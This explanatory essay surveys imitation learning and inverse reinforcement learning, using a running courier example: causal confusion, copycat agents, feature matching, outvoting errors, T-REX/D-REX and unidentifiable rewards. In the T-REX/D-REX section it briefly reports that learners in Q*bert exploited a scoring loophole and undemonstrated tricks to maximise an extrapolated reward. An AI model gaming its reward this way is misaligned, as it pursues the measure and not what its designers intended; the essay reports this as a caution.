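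In tasks with several steps, a later action can make an earlier error harmless. Suppose the courier turns left or right out of the depot according to the radio, but both ways lead to a junction where a sign shows whether the short road is open. The learner can turn either way at the depot and still choose correctly at the junction. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies the conditions for imitation in tasks like this. It also gives an example in which a driver hears car horns but the recordings have no sound, and every policy available to the learner scores 0.5 while the driver scores 1.

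Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random models of a task in which a later action can repair an earlier one. When they used the causal condition to choose the learner's inputs, its score differed from the expert's by 0.04% on average, compared with 0.26% for a clone that used every available input. Both gaps are tiny, which suggests that a randomly chosen hidden cause does far less harm than the one in the tail-light example, which was designed to show the problem.

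### Guessing what the expert knew

The learner's history can make up for the missing information only if it contains signs of the hidden cause besides the learner's own actions, such as heavier traffic on the ring road during a closure. Without such signs, the history can mislead. Suppose closures last ten days at a time, so the courier's records show ten-day runs on the ring road. A clone that remembers its recent trips would learn to stay on the ring road for ten days once it had started. But it would still start on a random day and then continue as if its own choice were evidence of a closure, and its average would still be 13.1 minutes.

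*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes what only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In its airline pricing example, the experts know about seasonal demand, which the records leave out, and the learner should try to infer it from the history. Recorded prices also move with operating costs that the experts did not know when they set their profit margins. The learner should ignore these movements, but the same costs have affected both the recent history and the current price, so ordinary cloning reproduces some of the noise as if the experts had intended it.

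Their remedy assumes that noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to today's noise. They look for a policy π that satisfies

E[a − π(h) | h_old] = 0

where a is the recorded action, h is the full history, h_old is the history up to k steps ago, and E[· | h_old] means the average given that older history. Today's noise is unrelated to h_old, so it averages out to zero, while h_old can still carry information about the season. Shao and colleagues prove that the learner's score is then at most H² · (c · ν · e + 2u) below that of a deterministic expert. Here H is the number of steps, e is the remaining error in the equation, and c depends on the shape of the noise. The factor ν is large when the older history is a poor guide to the present, and u measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. More demonstrations can reduce e but not u.

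In a simulation of the pricing task with 20,000 recorded steps, ordinary cloning did little better than random pricing, even when it used the history. The new method came closest to the experts. A method that removed the noise but ignored the season came second, and did almost as well as the new method when the noise lasted 20 steps, because a history that old contains little information about current demand. The new method relies on strong assumptions. The noise must simply add to the action, and the designer must know k or an upper bound on it, which Shao and colleagues concede generally cannot be verified from data.

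A learner that can try actions and see their rewards can sometimes work out what the demonstrations leave out. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a teacher who adapts to each pupil's way of learning, which the records omit. A clone of the teacher learns one policy for all pupils with the same grades and background. The paper's method uses the demonstrations to estimate which hidden types of pupil exist and how common each is, then finds out by trial which type it is dealing with. This works only if the hidden factor stays fixed during the trials. It would help a courier in a new town where one bridge is shut all year, but not in a town where the roads change every morning.

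Balazadeh and colleagues also suggest using the unpredictability of the experts' actions to judge how much the hidden factors matter. A small Δ helps, because a near-optimal expert's unpredictable choices are unlikely to be serious errors. But they may still reflect indifference, since a courier who likes both roads equally can be as unpredictable as one with a radio.

### Mistaking a by-product for a cause

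A clone can also fail when the learner sees everything the expert sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driver who brakes for pedestrians. Her dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever she brakes. A learner that sees the dashboard can predict her braking from the light and largely ignore pedestrians.

The wrong rule can match the records almost perfectly. Suppose the courier makes 20 stops on a 10-minute drive, and a recorder logs her actions ten times a second, which gives 6,000 moments. The rule "brake if the light was on a moment ago" is wrong only when she starts braking and when she lets go, which is 40 moments, or 0.7% of the total. But a van that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for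 Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe this pattern as typical of causal confusion, where the learner has a low error on the expert's data but performs poorly once it acts for itself.

This doesn't contradict the bounds on copying, which guarantee nothing at an error rate of 0.7% over 6,000 steps. But it shows that compounding errors can all come, as here, from one wrong rule rather than from scattered mistakes. More of the same data may barely change the learner's preference for that rule. Extra inputs can even make the learner perform worse, since a learner that could not see the dashboard would have had to watch the road. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, likewise warn that more data can worsen a learner's performance.

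In a common version, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem, the learner repeats the expert's previous action. Developers often give a learner the recent history so that it can judge speeds and directions, but the history also reveals what the expert has just done. People rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so repeating the last action predicts the expert very accurately, but a car that follows this rule stays still after its first stop.

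A learner can find out which inputs drive the expert only if something breaks the usual correlation between those inputs and the others. De Haan and colleagues did this by letting the learner test rival explanations in the environment or query the expert, though they acknowledged testing the remedy only in somewhat simplified settings. The copycat paper assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so its method needs no access to the environment during training. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state of runs and use the results to decide which observations to hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides an input that influences the expert.

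Reducing Δ would not help with causal confusion, because the driver in the dashboard example may already be flawless. A smooth driver might even make the copycat problem worse, because she changes her actions less often, so her last action is a better predictor of her next one.

### Skilled experts rarely show how to recover

A hundred recorded rounds by an expert courier who takes a wrong turn on one round in a thousand probably contain no recoveries, whereas a hundred by a novice who does so on one round in twenty contain about five.

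*Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters on a two-armed robot with six tasks, ranging from stacking bowls to opening a lock. For each task, skilled operators controlled the robot remotely to give 100 fluent demonstrations and 100 deliberate ones. In the deliberate ones, they moved normally until the parts were close together, then slowed down and made small corrections. Sometimes they approached off-centre on purpose and then recovered. Liu and colleagues trained the same type of model on each set and tested it 15 times per task.

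| Training data | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90.0% | 40.0% | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| Fluent, with extra weight on critical moments | 90.0% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
| Deliberate | 93.3% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of the deliberate demonstrations came from showing recoveries from a wider range of positions, rather than from spending more time on the difficult part. The training loss counts every camera frame equally, and the final positioning took 95 frames in a deliberate run but only 22 in a fluent one. To test whether this difference explained the benefit, they gave the critical frames of the fluent runs extra weight, so that the final positioning counted as 88 frames. Success rose only to 48.9%.

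That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of 44 successes with 51, out of 90 trials each, and the difference could easily be chance. The advantage of deliberate over fluent demonstrations is better supported. It appeared again with a separate robot model, π0.5, whose success rate on the hard tasks rose from 10.0% to 36.7%.

Deliberate demonstrations are one remedy, but they take up the operators' time. DAgger is another, but it needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Liu and colleagues also tried to make the fluent recordings more useful by training the model to predict how the scene would change over the next few moments. This raised overall success from 44.4% to 54.4%, and to 62.2% when they combined it with deliberate demonstrations.

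A smaller Δ would not make up for demonstrations that don't show how to recover from mistakes, and selecting for it could do harm. If the reward counts only success, fluent and deliberate runs that both finish the task have the same Δ. If it also counts speed, the deliberate operators have a larger Δ, even though they are better teachers. This doesn't conflict with the bounds that favour good experts, because those bounds are of little use when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm.

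### Limits that the learner does not share

Suppose there is a third route, under a railway bridge, that takes 7 minutes, but the courier's van is too tall for it. She takes the short road every day and averages 10 minutes. A learner that copies her in a lower van also averages 10 minutes. This meets the guarantee, but the learner could save 3 minutes by driving under the bridge.

*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators who do as well as their equipment allows. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may have to move it along one axis at a time, though the arm can move along all of them at once. When a real arm had to pick up an object, a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds per trial, while the paper's method took 12.

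This method trains the learner to reach the expert's goal without copying her actions. It first trains a network to estimate how close each state is to the goal, using the order of states in the demonstrations. A state n steps before the end gets the value γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. The learner then practises, and its reward for each move is the increase in this value. With γ = 0.9, moving from ten steps away to nine raises the value from 0.35 to 0.39.

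Earlier methods of this type gave a value of zero to states the expert had never visited, which penalised the learner for leaving the expert's path. Li and colleagues fill in these values from the learner's own runs. If the learner leaves the expert's path ten steps from the goal and rejoins it two steps from the goal, the states in between get values that rise smoothly from 0.35 to 0.81. The method fills in values only between states where the network's estimates are reliable, as measured by how much they vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

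In a simple grid world, the demonstrators could move only along rows and columns, so they went around two sides of a square. The learner could also move diagonally. The new method found the diagonal, which takes half as many moves, while all the others stayed on the demonstrated path. In a simulated maze, the demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration. The new method reached the goal in every run, and a clone reached it in 12%. Copying the demonstrators' low acceleration would make the clone slow but wouldn't stop it from reaching the goal, so ordinary copying errors probably contributed to its failures.

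Whether a smaller Δ would help depends on which policies count as possible. The courier is already optimal among drivers of tall vans. Her Δ is 3 minutes when she is compared with everything the learner's van can do, and an expert with a smaller Δ by that measure would be better to copy. The courier can't reduce this Δ by driving more skilfully, because she would need a lower van, just as the robot's operator would need a better joystick.

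Li and colleagues note that their method suits only tasks with a clear goal state, because it has to measure progress towards that state. It also assumes that the expert's detours are due to her limits. The courier might avoid the bridge because her van is too tall or because children play there. Her records could be the same in both cases, but a learner with a lower van should go under the bridge only in the first.

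## Can a learner match or beat the expert without copying?

The guarantees for copying hold for every possible reward function. A learner that needs such a broad guarantee has to act as the expert does, because any departure would score worse under some reward. If the designer can rule out some rewards in advance, the learner may match the expert while acting differently, and under some assumptions it can do better.

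### Matching averages instead of actions

Abbeel and Ng assumed in 2004 that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as speed or contact with another car. The designer lists the features, but nobody tells the learner their weights. Let μ(π) be the list of a policy's average totals for each feature over a run, with later steps counting for less. If w is the list of weights, then

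V(π) = w · μ(π)

where the dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. Two policies with the same feature averages therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the courier cares only about minutes and potholes, and that a canal road takes 10 minutes and has as many potholes as the short road. A learner could take the canal road on nine days in ten, chosen at random, and the ring road on the rest. It would take a different road from the courier on about 99 days in 100 and still score exactly as well.

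Close matching is enough, as Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), explain. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, and μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's averages μE, then

|V(π) − V(πE)| = |w · (μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ε

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly picks a set of feature weights, finds the best policy for those weights and computes that policy's feature averages. It ends with a random mixture of these policies whose feature averages are close to the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of situations. But the learner also needs to know or estimate the transitions, which isn't necessary for copying the expert.

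This bound limits both how much better and how much worse the learner can do than the expert. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly".

### Playing against the worst reward

To let the learner do better, Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look as bad as possible next to the expert's. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The learner's best worst-case advantage is

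v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μE]

where π may be a random mixture of policies. This can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the opponent had to choose first. The learner could then reply with the best policy for those weights, which scores at least as well as the expert's.

The advantage is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. Suppose the designer scores each road from 0 to 1 for quickness and for smoothness. The short road gets 1.0 for quickness and 0.2 for smoothness, and the ring road gets 0.4 and 1.0, so the courier averages 0.94 for quickness and 0.28 for smoothness. A riverside road that she never uses gets 1.0 and 0.5. A learner who takes it every day beats her by 0.06 on quickness and 0.22 on smoothness. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on quickness, and the learner still wins by 0.06.

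This works because the designer knows the sign of each weight, meaning that more quickness or smoothness is never bad. If the designer is unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend listing both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then penalize the learner for having either more or less of that feature than the expert. If every feature is listed with its negative, v* is zero and the learner must again match the expert's averages.

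Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy's averages compare worst with the expert's. After the last round, the learner picks one of the policies at random and follows it. With high probability, the value of this randomized policy is at least V(πE) + v* − ε. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method needs about k log k rounds.

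Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a simulation of a three-lane motorway. They defined the features so that speed counted as good, and collisions and leaving the road counted as bad.

| Expert watched | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Feature matching | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
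| | Game | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Feature matching | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner that watched the terrible driver did no better than one that watched nobody, so its improvement over her came from the features, whose signs partly describe the reward. The fast driver's demonstrations did change the result. Since the reward might count only speed, a learner that must never do worse than her has to drive as fast as she does, and it had some collisions as a result.

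The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how poorly the listed features can represent the true reward. If the designer lists quickness and smoothness but omits children's safety, the learner may beat the courier on both listed features by driving past a school that she avoids.

### One standard of correctness, countless ways to meet it

Choosing features is harder for written answers than for driving. Joshi and colleagues instead start from a list R of candidate reward functions, each a standard for marking answers, and assume that the true standard is on the list. The usual maximum likelihood analysis, which gives the bounds for copying, assumes a short list Π of candidate demonstrators instead.

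A list of possible standards for correct answers can be far shorter than a list of the demonstrator's possible habits. If a question has ten correct answers, one standard can identify them all. But a demonstrator who always answers correctly might use all ten or only some, which gives 1,023 possible sets of answers. With a hundred such questions, there are 1,023^100 possible habits, even if the demonstrator always picks evenly among the answers in each set.

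If the demonstrator is optimal, a short list of possible demonstrators can always be converted into an equally short list of possible standards. Each policy on the list gets a standard that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give. The standard built from the true demonstrator's policy may reject some good answers, but it accepts only the best ones, so a learner that satisfies it also does well by the true standard. In the other direction, two standards can yield an infinite list of demonstrators. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a short list of standards (a small reward class) is a strictly weaker assumption than a short list of demonstrators, at least when the demonstrator is optimal.

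In a simple example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Only 0 is acceptable under a strict standard, while both are acceptable under a lenient one. The strict standard is the true one, so an optimal demonstrator always answers 0. Because 0 is also acceptable under the lenient standard, no number of demonstrations can rule that standard out.

A natural way to apply maximum likelihood here is to consider every policy that is optimal under either standard. The policies with the highest likelihood all reproduce the demonstrator's answers to the questions in the data. The likelihood doesn't depend on how a policy answers new questions, so some of these policies answer 1 to all of them. If there are so many possible questions that nearly all those in the test are new, such a policy scores close to zero at any sample size. A real network trained only on answers of 0 would probably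 answer 0 to new questions too, but because of how networks generalise, not because the likelihood favours that answer.

A shorter list does not solve the problem. Suppose the learner considers one policy for each standard, and each policy picks uniformly at random among the answers its standard accepts. A single question has twenty possible answers, and the demonstrator always gives answer A. The true standard accepts A and ten others, while a false one accepts A and the remaining nine. The false standard's policy gives A a probability of 1/10, against 1/11 for the true standard's policy, so maximum likelihood chooses the false standard however many times the learner sees A. The learner is then right only one time in ten, because A is the only answer both standards accept. This doesn't contradict the bounds for copying, because the demonstrator's policy of always answering A is not on the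 list.

### Learning without finding out about mistakes

Joshi and colleagues' own method never tries to work out which answers the demonstrator prefers. In the version for right-or-wrong answers and a demonstrator who is always right, each candidate standard starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner:

1. gives the answer whose supporters, the standards that accept it, have the greatest total weight;
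2. sees the demonstrator's answer, but not whether its own was right;
3. sets to zero the weight of every standard that rejects the demonstrator's answer;
4. doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

This short run has four standards, T, A, B and C, and T is the true one. Each question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator always gives answer 2.

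| Question | Weights of T, A, B, C | Support for answer 1 | Support for answer 2 | Learner's answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A, B, C: 3 | T, B, C: 3 | 1 (tie) | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Second | 2, 0, 1, 1 | B, C: 2 | T, C: 3 | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 1 |
| Third | 2, 0, 0, 1 | C: 1 | T: 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

The learner makes one mistake, on the first question, and can't detect it, because it would have seen the same thing if B were the true standard and answer 1 were right. It still doubles T's weight. Without the doubling, the votes on the second and third questions would also have been ties, and a learner that broke every tie the wrong way would have got all three questions wrong. A plain majority vote among the surviving standards can make a number of mistakes proportional to the length of the list.

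With doubling, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of standards. The proof bounds the total weight, which starts at |R|. Doubling adds the weight of the standards that accept only the demonstrator's answer, and Step 3 removes at least the weight of those that accept only the learner's. Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, the weight removed is at least the weight added, so the total never exceeds |R|. The true standard starts with weight 1, never loses weight because it accepts every demonstration, and doubles in weight at each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the total, so 2^M ≤ |R|.

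With a million standards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces, even if an adversary picks them. If the learner may give k answers to each question and only the best one counts, the limit falls to log|R| / log(k + 1), where |R| is the number of standards. With a million standards and nine answers per question, the limit is 6.

For demonstrators who are sometimes wrong, the learner can't discard a standard after one disagreement. The general rule multiplies each weight by

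(1 + η)^(r* − r(ŷ)) · (1 − η)^(r* − r(y))

where r* is the highest reward that the standard r gives to any answer to this question, ŷ is the learner's answer, y is the demonstrator's, and η is a step size between 0 and 1. With η = 1 and right-or-wrong answers, this becomes the doubling rule. To turn it into a policy for new questions, the learner runs through the m demonstrations once, stores the policy it had at each point, and answers each new question with one of these at random. Leaving out constants, it falls short of the demonstrator by at most

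√(Δ · log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

where Δ is an upper limit on the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, which the designer uses to set η. The bound has the same form as the one for maximum likelihood, but with the number of standards in place of the number of demonstrators. With constants included, a million standards and 10,000 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most about 0.03 for an optimal demonstrator, 0.11 if Δ is at most 0.02, and 0.59 for any demonstrator at all (each with 95% probability).

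Syed and Schapire's 2007 game-based algorithm is closely related to Joshi and colleagues' rule. If each candidate reward is treated as a feature, the algorithm also keeps weights over rewards and looks for a policy that does well under all of them. Joshi and colleagues believe it can be adapted to give the slow rate, √(log|R| / m). Their own rule has a faster rate when the demonstrator is near-optimal, and it uses each demonstration only once.

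Neither method identifies the reward or copies the demonstrator. In an extreme case, there are infinitely many questions and every answer is correct. A learner then needs no demonstrations to get full marks, but no number of demonstrations would teach it how the demonstrator chooses among answers to all the questions.

Nobody can yet run this rule on a language model, because it stores a separate weight for every candidate reward, and if the candidates are neural networks, there are too many to list. Joshi and colleagues hope for practical approximations but leave open which rewards to consider and whether an approximation would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

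### Outvoting individual mistakes

An exact copy of one expert scores the same as that expert. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a group. If each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect copy of the pooled data scores the average of the experts' scores, so it can beat some of the experts but not the best one.

The result changes if the copier doesn't reproduce the probabilities it has learned. A generative model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses. At temperature 1 the model follows the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives its most probable answer. For a model that imitates many people, choosing the most probable answer amounts to taking a majority vote among them.

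Lowering the temperature can improve on even a single expert, but in place of the missing reward it relies on the assumption that the most common choice is the best one. A copy of the courier that always takes her most frequent road averages 10 minutes, compared with her 10.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement occurs whenever an expert sometimes picks at random and otherwise chooses the best action. But the same copy does worse than the courier if potholes make the short road the worse one, or if she takes the ring road because the radio reports a blockage.

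Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, whose database for ten months of 2023 held about a billion games. Each network saw only games by players up to a certain rating, and was given no information about the ratings, the rules or the position of the pieces. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

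By a chess engine's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they don't all blunder in the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. Consistent with this, moves in common positions were less varied in the data with higher rating limits. The explanation is plausible, but three networks are limited evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

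### Drawing on different experts

In *Transcendence*, every expert was equally likely to answer every question. But people tend to write about what they know, and this can help even a learner that copies them exactly. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the answers in their own field, a learner that copies them exactly, sampling at temperature 1, gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% right.

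Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and they call averaging out errors skill denoising. They tested both by training GPT-2, a small language model, on text from simulated experts about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each of 100 experts had a fifth of the facts right. The model got over 80% right when it gave its most probable answer, but it did little better than a single expert when it sampled at temperature 1. The right answer did not need a majority because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the roughly twenty experts who gave the right answer could easily outnumber those who agreed on any wrong one.

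In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, and many experts could share the same errors. With enough experts, the model was still almost perfectly accurate if they wrote mostly about what they knew, but its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other things. Selection therefore depends on people speaking more often about subjects where they are right, which is a reasonable assumption for lawyers on law but a doubtful one for subjects that attract confident amateurs.

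Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a person was born and another which language people speak there, and the model had to combine the two facts. A larger model with a billion parameters got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. The extra assumption here is that facts from different experts fit together in the same way as the combined facts in the training data. The model did more than denoise, but it still depended on facts that some expert had right.

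### Extrapolating from ranked attempts

A learner that copies demonstrations cannot tell good ones from bad ones without an additional signal of their quality. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a learner needs such a signal to exceed the expert. The signal can be a ranking. If somebody ranks the courier's 10-minute trips above her 14-minute ones, a learner might infer that shorter trips are better and try the 7-minute route under the railway bridge, which she never took.

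Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this into a method called T-REX. It trains a network to assign a reward to each situation so that better-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. For two demonstrations i and j with learned totals R(i) and R(j), the model's probability that j is better is

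exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

and training makes the given rankings as probable as possible. A second program then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward. A reward of zero everywhere would make any behaviour look optimal, but it cannot explain why one demonstration ranks above another.

Ranking people's attempts is tedious, so *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) produces the rankings automatically. Its method, D-REX, first trains a clone of the demonstrator. It then runs the clone with a growing share of random actions and ranks the noisier runs below the less noisy ones. After that it proceeds like T-REX. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that more noise makes the clone worse.

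Both papers used Atari games, with demonstrations from partly trained programs. The two sets of demonstrations differed, so the table compares each method with the best demonstration it was given.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
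| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two simulated robots that do not appear in the table. The margins are impressive, but both experiments used the true score in ways that a real application would not allow. T-REX's rankings came from the true scores, and each figure in the table is the best of three training runs, as judged by the true score.

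T-REX tolerated some errors in the rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. When people ranked videos of the games, they agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using their rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on most of the robot tasks when a learning program's attempts were ranked only by the order in which it produced them, on the assumption that later attempts were better.

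The huge Q*bert scores should be read with some caution. In the T-REX experiment, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the program still found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. A program that maximises an extrapolated reward may discover behaviour that the demonstrator never considered. That behaviour happened to earn points in Q*bert, but the same procedure scored nothing in Hero.

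For D-REX, Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations:

Δ > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here Δ is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, e is the learned reward's largest error in any situation, and d is the largest difference between the learner's feature averages and those of the best policy. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step earns at most 1 point, and the learned reward is off by at most 0.01. Then the last term is 2 points out of a possible 100, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will beat an expert within 2 points of the optimum. It is much easier to guarantee an improvement on a bad demonstrator than on a near-optimal one.

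D-REX's assumption that noise makes a clone worse can also fail. If potholes make the short road the worse choice, the courier averages 19.4 minutes, while choosing by coin toss would average 17. Adding noise to her clone would then improve it, but D-REX would rank the noisier runs lower and learn to avoid the ring road altogether.

### Newer substitutes for the reward

Recent methods replace the missing reward with other assumptions. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) trains a learner both to stay close to the expert's behaviour and to explore situations it is uncertain about. The paper reports better results than existing methods, but acknowledges that performance beyond the demonstrations depends partly on the true reward favouring novelty. That may hold in a video game where reaching new screens earns points, but it probably doesn't hold for a courier, who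 would lose time by trying unfamiliar streets.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) learns from demonstrators of mixed quality by training a model to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. The method needs queries to an expert and a setting for how much expertise to expect. On a simulated four-legged robot, it worked best with this setting near the middle of its range. With the least skilled demonstrators and low settings, the model classified every imperfect demonstration as bad, which left nothing to learn from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* relies on a declared limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, instead of a ranking.

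Imitation learning usually doesn't try to surpass the expert's performance, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). A copy of the expert can still be useful when the expert is a slow planning program, because a trained network runs faster and can handle problems too large for the planner.

### Errors that every expert makes

Suppose 60 out of 100 couriers wrongly believe that the railway bridge is closed. A copy of the whole group at temperature 1 avoids the bridge on 60% of trips, whereas a majority vote avoids it on every trip. A low temperature removes scattered errors, but it also makes the copy certain to repeat an error that most of the couriers share. Abreu and colleagues observe that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so we cannot rely on a vote to correct them. Selection can help if the other 40 couriers talk about the bridge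 more than the 60 do, but not if all 100 are wrong.

Rankings of the couriers' trips would not reveal the mistake either. If an error lowers the return by the same amount in every demonstration, it cancels out of the formula that compares R(i) and R(j). D-REX may even reinforce the error. The noise D-REX adds makes a consistent habit rarer, so the habit is most common in the runs it ranks highest, and the learned reward is likely to favor the habit as if the demonstrator wanted it.

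To correct an error that all the experts share, the learner needs information from outside their demonstrations. Syed and Schapire specified that collisions were bad, so their learner avoided hitting other cars even though its only expert hit them on purpose.

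## Which goals fit the behaviour of a perfectly optimal expert?

An expert's errors are not the only obstacle to learning what she wants. Suppose the courier makes none, so her suboptimality gap Δ is exactly zero. She takes the short road every holiday morning, and the learner has watched for so long that it knows her policy perfectly. A huge number of reward functions still fit. Together they make up the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. (If the learner knew only that Δ was small, the set would be larger still.)

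### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell described this set exactly in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for rewards that depend only on the situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. Let R be the list of rewards for all situations, Pa the table of transition probabilities under action a, and Pπ the same table under the expert's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

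(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every situation. Here I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor.

In the formula, (I − γPπ)⁻¹R equals R + γPπR + γ²Pπ²R + …, which is the total discounted reward from each situation onwards if the expert's policy is always followed. If we call this V, the condition becomes PπV ≥ PaV. This means the expert's action must be at least as good as any other action, if the expert's policy is followed afterwards.

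For the courier's single choice, this means only that the short road's reward is at least as high as the ring road's. Rewards of −10 for the short road and −14 for the ring road satisfy this condition, but so do 1 and 0, or 0 and −1,000.

A constant reward always satisfies the condition, because V is then the same everywhere and the two sides are equal. Under such a reward, anything the courier could do is optimal, including what she did. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, however many environments the learner sees her in.

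More data helps the learner find a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) consider a learner that has to estimate the transitions from samples. If some reward favours the expert's choices by a clear margin, then with n situations and k actions, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk) is enough to find a reward that makes her policy optimal. But when this margin exists, infinitely many rewards make her policy optimal, even ignoring differences of scale, so the learner is not guaranteed to find the expert's own reward.

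Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This is a reasonable tie-breaker but not evidence about the expert. Amin and Singh tested it in simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the learner saw the agent's full policy in only one maze, its estimate of at least one square's reward was off by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings of the many tried.

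### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every situation, never changes which policies are optimal. Scoring the courier in seconds instead of minutes makes no difference, and neither does a fixed bonus that she gets whatever she does. (This holds for tasks that never end. If her choices affected when the task ended, a bonus for every step could reward her for dawdling.)

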